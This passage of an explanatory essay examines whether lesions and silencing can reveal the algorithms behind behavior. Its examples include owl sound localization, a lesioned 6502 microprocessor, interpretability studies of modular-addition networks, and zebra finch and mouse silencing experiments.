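where t_R and t_L are the times at which the sound reaches the right and left ears, and d_R and d_L are the delays along the fibers from those ears to the neuron. If the sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds early, the most active neuron is the one whose fiber from the right ear adds 100 microseconds more than its fiber from the left. The place of the most active neuron in the row therefore gives the direction of the sound.

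Experimenters looked for these parts in barn owls. They found fibers that act as delay lines and neurons that detect coincidences, and largely confirmed the predictions of Jeffress's model. Krakauer and colleagues say that the layout of the owl's circuit fits only this algorithm. They doubt that anyone who didn't already have the algorithm in mind would have arrived at the explanation by recording from the owl's auditory system and staining its cells.

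Gerbils solve the same problem with a different circuit and algorithm. According to Benedikt Grothe and others, the gerbil has no such row of neurons. Most of the neurons that compare when a sound reaches each ear respond best to time differences too large for the gerbil's small head to produce. Within the range its head can produce, a neuron's firing rises steadily as the sound moves toward one side, and the gerbil can judge direction by comparing the overall activity of the neurons on the two sides of its brain. Precisely timed inhibition helps set the neurons' preferred time differences. When experimenters blocked this inhibition with a drug, the preferred differences moved toward zero.

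Blocking inhibition shows that interventions can help to identify an algorithm. It was informative because the experimenters measured the neurons' preferred time differences, about which the two algorithms make different predictions. Silencing all of these neurons and testing whether the animal could still locate a sound would probably have revealed a similar deficit in an owl and a gerbil.

This also reveals a gap in the argument from degeneracy. Two species may use different algorithms, but that doesn't make either algorithm hard to discover. A good experiment on owls could identify the owl's circuit whatever gerbils do. The argument needs the stronger premise that the rival algorithms predict the same result for the experiment the researchers carried out. This is true of silencing the relay in the click task, but not of blocking inhibition in the gerbil.

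Degeneracy within a single animal causes more trouble. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which people adapt their movements to a disturbance, such as a screen that shows their hand movements rotated by some angle. Scientists had explained this adaptation as the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, learning from errors. Behavioral work showed that people also learn from reward and use deliberate strategies. These processes run at the same time, and together they can look like pure learning from errors. The balance depends on the instructions and feedback people receive, so the size of the deficit after damage to the cerebellum might also depend on what the experimenter told them to do.

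### Whether behavioral work has to come first

Krakauer and colleagues think not only that silencing isn't enough, but that behavioral research should usually come before research on neurons. One of their examples is slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Loss of dopamine causes the slowness, and drugs that raise dopamine partly relieve it for a while, but this doesn't explain why less dopamine should make people slow. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that they had lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast, because of a change in how they weighed effort against accuracy. Researchers then designed similar experiments for mice. They found cells deep in the brain whose activity rose and fell with the vigor of the mouse's movements, and silencing these cells made the movements less vigorous. The silencing experiment tested an idea about motivation that came from the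 earlier work on patients. Without that work, it would have been one more demonstration that some cells are involved in movement.

Their example of electric fish shows what can go wrong without such work. These fish find prey in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field that they generate. For years researchers studied this sense by distorting the field across the fish's whole body, but fish treat a distortion of that size as a signal from another fish. Real prey disturbs only a small patch of the field. After researchers tracked the fish and worked out what the fish's brains receive during a hunt, they began using small distortions and discovered a filter in the hindbrain that handles the two kinds of signal differently.

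The owl example is good evidence that an experimenter needs a stated hypothesis about the algorithm, but weaker evidence that the hypothesis has to come from studying behavior. The experimenters needed a precise algorithm in advance, and Jeffress had already described it in terms of nerve fibers and cells. Watching owls and gerbils turn toward sounds would probably not have been enough to tell their algorithms apart, since both animals succeed.

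### Necessity tests as a first step

Anderson and Sternberg reply to Krakauer and colleagues directly, though briefly. They don't try to settle what counts as understanding, and they accept that some sciences manage without interventions, as when astronomers found the laws of planetary motion without adding or removing a planet. They defend interventions for studying living things, in which many processes vary together. A researcher who only records will find many correlations, and most of them may be epiphenomena, side effects that have no influence on the process being studied.

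Anderson and Sternberg give two cases in which researchers lost years studying correlates instead of causes. Cancer researchers studied changes in the membranes and internal skeletons of tumor cells for decades before genetic tests identified the genes that turn cells cancerous. Biologists who studied daily rhythms spent years on genes and proteins that rose and fell with the body's clock but only reflected its output. Anderson and Sternberg compare tests of necessity and sufficiency to the Hershey–Chase experiment, which showed that viruses pass on their hereditary information in nucleic acid, not protein. They cite James Watson's remark that such experiments may not give the answer but "show you where to look".

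Suppose that recordings in the click task turn up ten brain areas that respond to the clicks, some of which may have no effect on the choice. Silencing the areas one at a time would show that the relay is worth studying and make some of the others less likely candidates, although it would miss any area with a working backup. This is valuable information that testing the animal with the sequence right, left, left would not have provided. But the experimenter still wouldn't know whether the animal is a counter or a follower.

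The reply therefore refutes the view that necessity tests are useless, but it does not refute the conclusion of Krakauer and colleagues. It does weaken their view about the order of research. An experimenter who has established from behavior that the animal counts still needs to find out which of the ten areas to study, and starting by silencing areas may save a lot of time.

One of Anderson and Sternberg's own examples shows that a genetic test can do more than show where to look. Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer found the *period* gene by studying mutant fruit flies. Some had no daily rhythm, which could happen for many reasons. Others had a regular rhythm of about 19 or 28 hours. It is hard to see how a mutation could make the clock run regularly but too fast or too slow without affecting the process that keeps time.

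### Intervening on cells and molecules

The philosopher John Bickle defends a more ambitious view of interventions. Sullivan quotes his summary of how much of neuroscience works, "intervene cellular/molecularly and track behaviorally", a strategy Bickle called "reduction-in-practice". Krakauer and colleagues cite him for the argument that researchers can now manipulate circuits directly, and so discover causal relations where they once had only correlations. They also cite him for a view they reject, that molecular biology should be the model for understanding in neuroscience. But they say even Bickle concedes Marr's point that describing neurons' activity and connections is not the same as knowing what the neurons are doing to cause behavior.

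In the click task, working at a finer scale doesn't help by itself. If an experimenter finds the receptor through which the relay's neurons receive input and blocks it with a drug, both animals fall to 50% again. The experimenter learns more about how the relay works, but not about what happens to the clicks after they leave it. This experiment is open to Sullivan's criticism that researchers who use this strategy rarely check what an intervention does to the areas between the target and the behavior.

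Finer timing can help a great deal. Suppose the experimenter uses light to silence the relay only during the last of the three clicks. The follower has already made its choice and stays at 75%. The counter now has only two clicks to use. On half of the trials when it is paying attention, the two clicks agree and give the right answer. On the other half they cancel out and it has to guess, so its accuracy when attentive is 75%. It still lapses on half of all trials, so its overall accuracy falls to 62.5%.

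| Relay | Counter correct | Follower correct |
|---|---|---|
| Working throughout | 75% | 75% |
| Silenced throughout | 50% | 50% |
| Silenced during the last click | 62.5% | 75% |

Bickle has a point, since brief silencing can separate the two algorithms without changing the sequences, which a lesion could never do. But the experimenter has to think of silencing the last click alone, and the reason to do so is that only one of the rules uses it. Someone who tried many timings without either rule in mind could get the same result by chance, but would still have to work out what kind of rule would produce it.

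### Mechanisms and the models that describe them

Craver belongs to a group of philosophers, the mechanists, who think that to explain something is to describe the mechanism responsible for it. William Bechtel, another mechanist, defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what they do and how they are organized. Researchers use interventions to find the parts and discover which of them affect which. David Kaplan and Craver add that a mathematical model explains a behavior only if its variables correspond to things in the mechanism and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those things. A model that fits the behavior but doesn't meet this condition only describes the behavior.

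Mechanists can accept nearly everything in the argument of Krakauer and colleagues, who borrow the idea of a filler term from Craver and the definition of a mechanism from Bechtel. In the click task, silencing the relay establishes one part and one causal connection. Diagrams of the counter's mechanism and the follower's would both include that connection, but they would differ farther along. The counter has some part whose activity changes with every click and holds its value between clicks, while the follower has a part that the first click sets and later clicks don't affect. A mechanist would say that an experimenter who has silenced only the relay has barely begun to describe the mechanism.

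Starting with just one part is hard, though. As Mace points out, a part's input has already passed through earlier parts, and the behavior that the experimenter measures depends on later ones. Neuroscientists therefore need to know something about what the other parts do to work out what this one does, and they can't yet hold the rest of a circuit steady while they change one part.

The real disagreement is over what behavioral evidence can show. Krakauer and colleagues think that a behavioral experiment can be highly informative without any work on neurons, and the animal's response to the sequence right, left, left supports this view. It shows that the animal isn't following the first click, which silencing the whole relay could not have shown. With enough other sequences, the experimenter could become confident that the animal counts.

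But an animal could count the clicks in more than one way. It could keep a separate tally for each side and compare the two at the end, or keep a single total that goes up with every click on the right and down with every click on the left. If neither procedure makes mistakes, both lead to the same choice on every sequence, so the experimenter can't tell which one the animal uses by choosing better sequences.

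An intervention could distinguish these algorithms. If the animal keeps two tallies, silencing the neurons that hold the left one partway through a trial would erase the count of left clicks so far and spare the right count, whereas if it keeps a single total, erasing that total would remove the contribution of clicks from both sides. Kaplan and Craver's condition is useful here because it requires the experimenter to say which neurons hold which quantity, and each answer predicts different errors when those neurons are silenced.

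## Lesions in systems whose workings are already known

The counter and the follower were easy to compare because the example began with their rules. Nobody knows the rules for a real animal, so a researcher who draws the wrong conclusion from a lesion may never find out. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, the computer scientist Eric Jonas describes a vicious circle in which researchers can't test their methods of analysis without the data, and can't tell whether the data will be useful without tested methods. One way out is to lesion a machine that people designed and see whether the design can be worked out from the results.

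### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the microprocessor study that Krakauer and colleagues cite, Jonas and Kording examined the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had already photographed the silicon and traced its wiring, producing a map of 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) accurate enough to run old video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the simulation still drew each game's first frame.

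| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two of the three | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

Jonas and Kording lesioned a transistor in this study by forcing its input high, which left the switch permanently on but still in the circuit. Leaving it permanently off might have stopped different games.

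By the usual reasoning, each of the 186 transistors in the last row is necessary for one game but not for the other two. If one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the pair forms a double dissociation, which neuroscientists often treat as good evidence that two parts have separate functions. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" after suggesting that perhaps there is a Donkey Kong transistor.

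The chip has no parts for particular games. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The chip does this with an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Each game is a program in memory, and all three use the same adder.

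A fault in the adder can still stop one game and not the others. Suppose the carry from one bit to the next is stuck at 1. Additions that should produce a carry there still come out right. If Space Invaders makes only such additions before its first frame, it starts normally, while Donkey Kong crashes because it needs a 0 there. Similarly, a shop whose sums never needed a carry could use the cash register with the cut carry wire for years. Another shop might get wrong totals on the first day, but that wouldn't mean the wire's function was to serve that shop.

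The label also depends on which games the experimenter tests. A transistor that Donkey Kong and Pitfall both need would have looked specific to Donkey Kong if Jonas and Kording had left out Pitfall. They considered a fourth game, Asteroids, but dropped it because it didn't reliably produce a picture in the simulation. Adding it could have shown that some of the 186 transistors were not specific to one game.

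Jonas and Kording's other methods did little better. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a neuron in the visual system might, although none of the examples was directly related to that pixel's brightness. A statistical method for inferring influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results), but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but they recognized them only because they already had a list of the chip's signals for comparison.

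### Would a better experiment have worked?

One objection is that a single transistor is too small to have a function worth naming. Jonas and Kording accept that lesioning something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. But larger lesions would not always help. Removing either the adder or the instruction decoder would presumably stop all three games, so an experimenter who knew only which games had failed could not distinguish the two parts.

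Krakauer and colleagues object instead to what Jonas and Kording counted as behavior. The chip ran each game for ten seconds with nobody playing, which Krakauer and colleagues regard as a fragment of activity, not behavior. They doubt that a complete recording of a real game would have helped either, because Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis to test with it. They suggest starting like an engineer copying the machine, who would first work out what the game requires: where the characters are on the screen, how the score changes, and what the joystick does. The engineer could then ask how the chip meets each requirement.

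This would be a better way to find out which parts of the chip matter for what, but it would not necessarily reveal how the chip computes. A programmer could rewrite Donkey Kong for a processor with a different design without the player noticing. Studying the gameplay would reveal the rules of the game, which are part of the program, but not how the processor adds two numbers.

Jonas and Kording's own remedy is more promising. They say that lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. If the chip only added pairs of numbers, a broken carry would produce wrong sums of a recognizable kind, as it does in the cash register. The experimenter would need to record the sums themselves and have some idea of what an adder is. Jonas and Kording make the second point too, saying that they could have searched for adders if they had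 known the chip contained them.

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, the neuroscientist Michael Lewicki objects that chips and brains are "not really comparable", and that one group's failure with a chip doesn't mean a whole field working for decades will fail with the brain. But he agrees that it is very hard to deduce what a circuit does by inspecting its components, and that more data won't solve the problem without theory.

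Benster points out in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that a damaged computer tends either to crash or to run, while damage to a brain often changes behavior subtly. He describes an experiment in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. Destroying some groups made the fish swim less vigorously, but after losing an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. A graded change like this can be more informative than a crash. But the contrast arises partly because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a first frame appeared, so a chip that drew it in the wrong colors, or got the score wrong a minute later, would have counted as undamaged.

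Most of the other differences between the chip and the brain should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also does the same thing every time, and the experimenters could reach every part of it. Jonas and Kording's result shows that a complete set of single lesions, with no noise and no missing data, can fail to reveal the design of a fairly simple machine. It can't show that lesions will fail to explain a brain, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from processors to brains.

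Not every kind of intervention fails, either. Benster suggests setting the inputs of a small group of transistors and reading its output. A gate with two inputs has only four combinations to try, and the results show whether it computes AND, OR or something else. A one-bit adder has three inputs, counting the carry, so it has eight combinations. Repeating this for larger and larger circuits could recover much of the chip's design. But the experimenter has to know where each module begins and ends, and Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules of this kind.

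### Lesioning several parts at once

Jonas and Kording's single lesions would also miss any part that has a backup. Lesioning several parts at once can reveal these parts, but testing the different combinations produces so many results that researchers need a way to summarize what each part contributes.

A popular choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine starting with every part lesioned and restoring the parts one at a time in a random order. When part *i* comes back, performance changes by some amount. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the formula:

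φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S runs over every set of parts that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the performance when only the parts in S are working. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come back before *i*. If performance is zero with everything lesioned, the parts' values add up to the intact system's performance.

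Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a network of 19 artificial neurons that played Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had set its wiring and connection strengths. The network played only modestly well, scoring 337 points on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

In tests that lesioned one part at a time, silencing a neuron labeled 0 made little difference, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This is puzzling because silencing the neuron also removes that connection, along with ten others.

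The network's wiring explains why cutting neuron 0's connection to itself hurt performance. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron, labeled −4, excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive and the network kept outputting "no action". When Fakhar and Hilgetag also cut the connection from neuron −4, performance recovered. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first, and they first described it in cats.

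The table compares a simplified version of this pair of connections with the OR and AND systems from the two-neuron example. A 1 means that the system works, and a 0 means that it fails. Parts 1 and 2 are neurons A and B in the OR and AND systems, and the self-connection and the connection from neuron −4 in the simplified version.

| | A OR B | A AND B | Self-connection and input |
|---|---|---|---|
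| Both parts intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only part 1 lesioned | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only part 2 lesioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both parts lesioned | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of part 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of part 2 | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | +1 |

In the OR system, A adds 1 if it is restored first and nothing if it is restored second. In the AND system, the reverse is true. A's average contribution is therefore one half in both systems, and so is B's. The full set of lesions distinguishes OR from AND, but the Shapley values don't, because they are these averages.

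Fakhar and Hilgetag recover some of it with a measure of interaction, which is the joint contribution of two parts minus what each contributes while the other is lesioned. This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for AND, which indicates that the parts are redundant in OR and depend on each other in AND. But the third system also scores +1, although its parts are related differently, with one suppressing a signal that the other delivers. In the real network, these two connections had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

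The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron, and Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased picture. This is only partly fair, because silencing neuron 0 in the intact network does very little harm. Its high Shapley value is an average over many versions of the network with other parts missing, and almost none of these versions would occur in normal play. The two methods measure different things, and someone who wants to know what the intact network relies on may prefer the single lesion.

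Fakhar and Hilgetag are clear that a Shapley value doesn't show what computation a part performs. They used the values to decide where to look, then worked out the mechanism from the wiring and the neurons' activity. Later versions of the method record more than one overall score for each part. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) tracks how each part's contribution changes over time. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to networks with many outputs, so that in a network that generates faces, each unit's contribution is an array the size of the images. Such an array could show, for example, that a unit mainly affects the mouth. This reveals much more about the unit's role than a single number does, but it doesn't show what the unit computes from its inputs.

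### Two ways to add on a clock

Nobody designs the algorithm that a trained network uses, but researchers can read all of its weights. If the network is small enough, they may be able to work out the algorithm completely. Many have tried this with modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers a and b and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by some number p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1.

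Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found an algorithm for this in a transformer with a single layer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the idea as turning each number into a rotation and performing one rotation after the other. The network places a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It does the same with b, and then combines the two by multiplication, using identities such as

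cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers can score almost as high. If p is 59 and k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.994. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but the wrong answers that come close differ from one frequency to another.

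Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by studying the weights, and supported it with ablations. But they ablated frequencies, which would have made no sense as targets before they suspected that the network was using waves. Knowing the algorithm also helped them explain why the network first memorized its examples and only much later, and suddenly, began to answer new sums correctly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that the parts of the general algorithm had been forming smoothly before that jump.

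In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and found that some similar networks seemed to use another, the pizza. It starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour dial, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies toward 2, and the point halfway between 10 and 6 lies toward 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the dial, and every pair that does has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. A network can therefore find the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls, as if the dial were a pizza cut into slices.

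The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the center of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 6. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it, and the signal for those pairs is weak. The formulas show the difference:

clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

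The clock algorithm always gives the correct answer a score of 1, while the score the pizza algorithm gives it depends on how far apart a and b are. Both algorithms can be highly accurate when they use several frequencies, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues compared two trained networks, one with ordinary attention, which can multiply, and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so can only add.

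| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm that fits | Pizza | Clock |

Gradient symmetry compares the effects of making the same small change to the vector for a and to the vector for b. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the vectors matters, so the two effects are the same. The clock algorithm multiplies the vectors, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is near 0 when the score of the right answer depends mainly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, and nearer 1 when a − b hardly matters.

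The last measurement is an ablation in which Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the vectors for the input numbers except one or more circles. With only one circle left, the network with constant attention got 32.8% of sums right. Its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. This difference is much better evidence about the algorithm than the overall accuracy alone. With the inputs reduced to single circles, the pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

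### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of a single, more abstract method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

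A neuron that responds to a wave can provide such a clue. If p is 66 and the frequency is 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. If p is 67, the wave repeats every slightly more than six numbers, so the neuron groups numbers this way only approximately. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to certain groups, and a few frequencies together identify one number.

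To test this, they replaced neurons with fitted waves in many networks and found that accuracy usually did not fall much. In transformers with several layers, they needed more complicated waves after the first layer. Their theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained closely matched this prediction. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same way but store their lists differently.

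Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the neurons in the first layer after attention in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs for a single frequency formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, whereas the clock should have produced a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and networks with constant and ordinary attention remained nearly identical in later layers.

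This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but the differences they measured remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared later layers by their topology, which counts features such as loops regardless of size. Two networks could have the same topology and still differ in how strongly their scores depend on a − b.

The argument is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. The account based on remainders may be enough to explain how networks narrow down the answer, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether a − b matters. McCracken and colleagues can be right about the first question and Zhong and colleagues about the second. Showing that a neuron is necessary would not help with either, because each of these accounts implies that some neurons are necessary.

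### Transformers built around a known circuit

Other researchers build transformers whose circuits they know in advance. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so users know which component carries out each step. InterpBench, a collection released in 2024, contains transformers trained to follow known circuits, with weights closer to those of ordinary models than Tracr's are. Researchers can run automated circuit searches on these models, including searches based on ablation or patching, and check which of the true components and connections they find and how many false ones they add.

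This is a fairer test of ablation than the chip was, because the benchmark measures whether a circuit search finds parts and connections, which is what the search is meant to do. Even a search with a perfect score would not show what each part does. If a search found every connection in a transformer compiled to reverse a list, the researcher would know which attention heads the program uses and how they connect, but would still have to work out that one head calculates the length of the list and another uses that length to decide where each item goes.

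## Animal experiments in which silencing, lesions and recordings disagree

Researchers can check a conclusion about a chip or a small trained network against its wiring, but they can't do this for a finch or a monkey. They can instead manipulate the same brain area in several ways, or record from it as well as silence it, and see whether the results agree. Often they don't, and a deficit that looked easy to explain turns out to have several possible causes.

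### A song and a lever press

An adult male zebra finch sings a courtship song that it learned when young and repeats in nearly the same form each time. Researchers believe that a brain area called HVC generates the song's timing. Nif is one of the areas that excite HVC. McCasland (1983) recorded patterned activity in Nif during song, found that normal song depended on it, and concluded that Nif produces a "learned central motor program for song".

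Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that destroying Nif and silencing it had different effects on finches' songs. They destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five finches, and when the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In another experiment with five birds, they silenced Nif with muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young finches, or of adults that have lost HVC.

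The deficit came from silencing Nif, not from the drug leaking into HVC. The same dose injected 0.3 to 0.5 millimeters above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song intact, and a third of the dose in Nif itself still ruined it. McCasland's theory would explain the deficit. But if Nif held the program for the song, a bird that lost Nif should not be able to sing it two days later without having practiced.

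To find out what happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. They concentrated on the four birds (of 11) that lost more than 80% of it. Background activity in HVC collapsed at once and recovered over several hours. The birds sang again after a little over an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and by the third HVC's activity during song differed from its old pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings. The more of Nif a bird lost, the more its HVC activity changed.

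Otchy and colleagues propose that HVC neurons normally rely on excitation from Nif to reach the level at which they fire. Without it, many don't reach that level until they compensate by becoming more excitable, a change neuroscientists call homeostatic. The researchers simulated HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons, each exciting the next. When they removed the input from Nif, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end. Letting the neurons adjust their excitability fixed both problems. Real birds without Nif also sang more slowly at first and broke off early more often.

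Otchy and colleagues don't claim to have excluded other mechanisms, and a similar experiment suggests that recovery can be only partial. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches in which researchers permanently silenced many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days and then recovered songs very like their old ones, although some HVC activity was still abnormal.

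On the homeostatic account, Nif is permissive rather than instructive for adult song, meaning that a sudden loss of Nif's activity disrupts HVC, but HVC gets no essential information from Nif. A later result fits this view. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond light pulses, aimed at light-sensitive Nif fibers in HVC, did not measurably change the songs of four birds, although similar light altered HVC's firing under anesthesia. If Nif controlled the song moment by moment, a disturbance of that length should have affected it, unless the disturbance was too weak.

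Otchy and colleagues found a similar conflict in rats. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each had its own precise sequence of paw movements for doing so. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this when tested 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex. But injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely disrupted both the timing and the paw movements, even though the drug probably reached less tissue than the lesions had removed. One rat did badly on the lowest dose of muscimol and later had its motor cortex lesioned. Ten days after the lesion, it pressed the lever as well as before. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even when the light lasted only 50 milliseconds and was too weak to move a resting rat.

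Nobody has yet traced the circuit that performs the lever skill, so the homeostatic explanation is weaker for rats than for finches. Rats do need their motor cortex to learn the lever task. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *A robust role for motor cortex*, found that rats without it crossed an obstacle course normally by many measures but were impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed, a deficit that tests on the stable course alone would have missed.

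Arguments of this kind go back at least to 1881, when Friedrich Goltz and David Ferrier debated at a medical congress in London, as Lopes and colleagues recount. Goltz showed a dog that could walk and avoid obstacles despite large cortical lesions, and Ferrier showed a monkey paralyzed on one side by a lesion of the motor cortex. The two species depend on the motor cortex to different degrees, and when the brains were examined, Goltz's lesions proved smaller than expected.

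### Mice that recover while the silencing continues

Some researchers conclude that an area is permissive if the animal recovers after a permanent lesion there. Slonina and colleagues object that the area may have been instructive and another circuit may have taken over its function. The finches had no practice before their songs returned, which makes relearning unlikely, but in many tasks an animal practices every time the experimenter tests it.

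*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes two such cases. Mice that lost their whisker cortex could do a whisker task again within about two days, but only through experience with the task. Mice that lost their auditory cortex could tell tones apart again within hours, but other mice did not recover when researchers used light to keep the area silent for the same length of time. Losing tissue may set off compensation that silencing doesn't.

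Quintana and colleagues wanted a manipulation that lasted like a lesion but was reversible. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1) in mice that licked a spout when they saw a striped patch on a screen. The patch varied in contrast. Their main measure was the detection threshold, the contrast at which a mouse's rate of licking was halfway between its lowest and highest levels. Removing V1 on one side raised the threshold, which then fell over the next week but didn't fully return to normal. The lesion had also killed many cells in the part of the thalamus that sends input to V1, so the lasting part of the deficit might not have been due to the loss of V1 alone.

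The main experiment used 13 mice whose V1 neurons carried a light-sensitive channel that silences them, and it had three stages:

1. For six days, the light came on in a random third of trials. On these trials the mice needed much higher contrast to detect the patch.
2. For the next six days, apart from a transition day, the light stayed on throughout each session of about an hour. Detection recovered, although V1 was still largely silent.
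3. The light then went back to a third of trials. The deficit returned.

In recordings from V1, brief light reduced the response to a full-contrast patch by 83% and continuous light reduced it by 76%, so the recovery in the second stage was not simply due to V1 becoming active again. Quintana and colleagues compare three explanations of the recovery, all of which describe the first two stages in the same way.

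| Explanation | Light on some trials | Light on all session | Light on some trials again |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 only excites another area, which adjusts to its loss | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| The mouse permanently relearns the task through another circuit | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| The mouse relies on V1 by default and uses another circuit only while V1 stays silent | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |
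| Observed | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |

They conclude that V1 is instructive and the default source of information for this task. The first explanation could still be right if the other area lost its adjustment whenever V1 was working normally. In that case, the mice should have started each continuous session badly, because V1 had been active since the previous one. But their hit rates in the first fifth of a session matched those at the end of the session before. A fifth of a session is about 11 minutes, so this check could miss an adjustment that took only two or three minutes. However, when the mice were first given continuous light, their performance hadn't returned to normal after half a session, so the adjustment could be that quick only if it had become much faster with practice.

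How quickly the mice recovered is less certain. According to the preprint's text, their threshold was nearly normal on the first full day of continuous light, but judging by the statistics in a figure caption, it was still closer to the silenced level. Both the text and the caption show a clear recovery by the sixth day.

The silenced mice could also have recovered without using another circuit. Suppose V1's response grows in proportion to contrast, and the mouse licks when the response passes a certain level. If it normally detects a contrast of 5%, cutting the response by 76% raises its threshold to about 21%. While most trials are normal, the mouse has little reason to lick for weaker responses. Once every trial is silenced, it can lower the level it requires and detect 5% again. When normal trials return, it raises the level, and the deficit comes back on the silenced trials. Noise in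 the neurons would limit how well this works. The mice with lesions recovered in part without any V1 on the lesioned side, so other tissue must be able to support some detection, but the three stages alone don't show that the silenced mice relied on such tissue.

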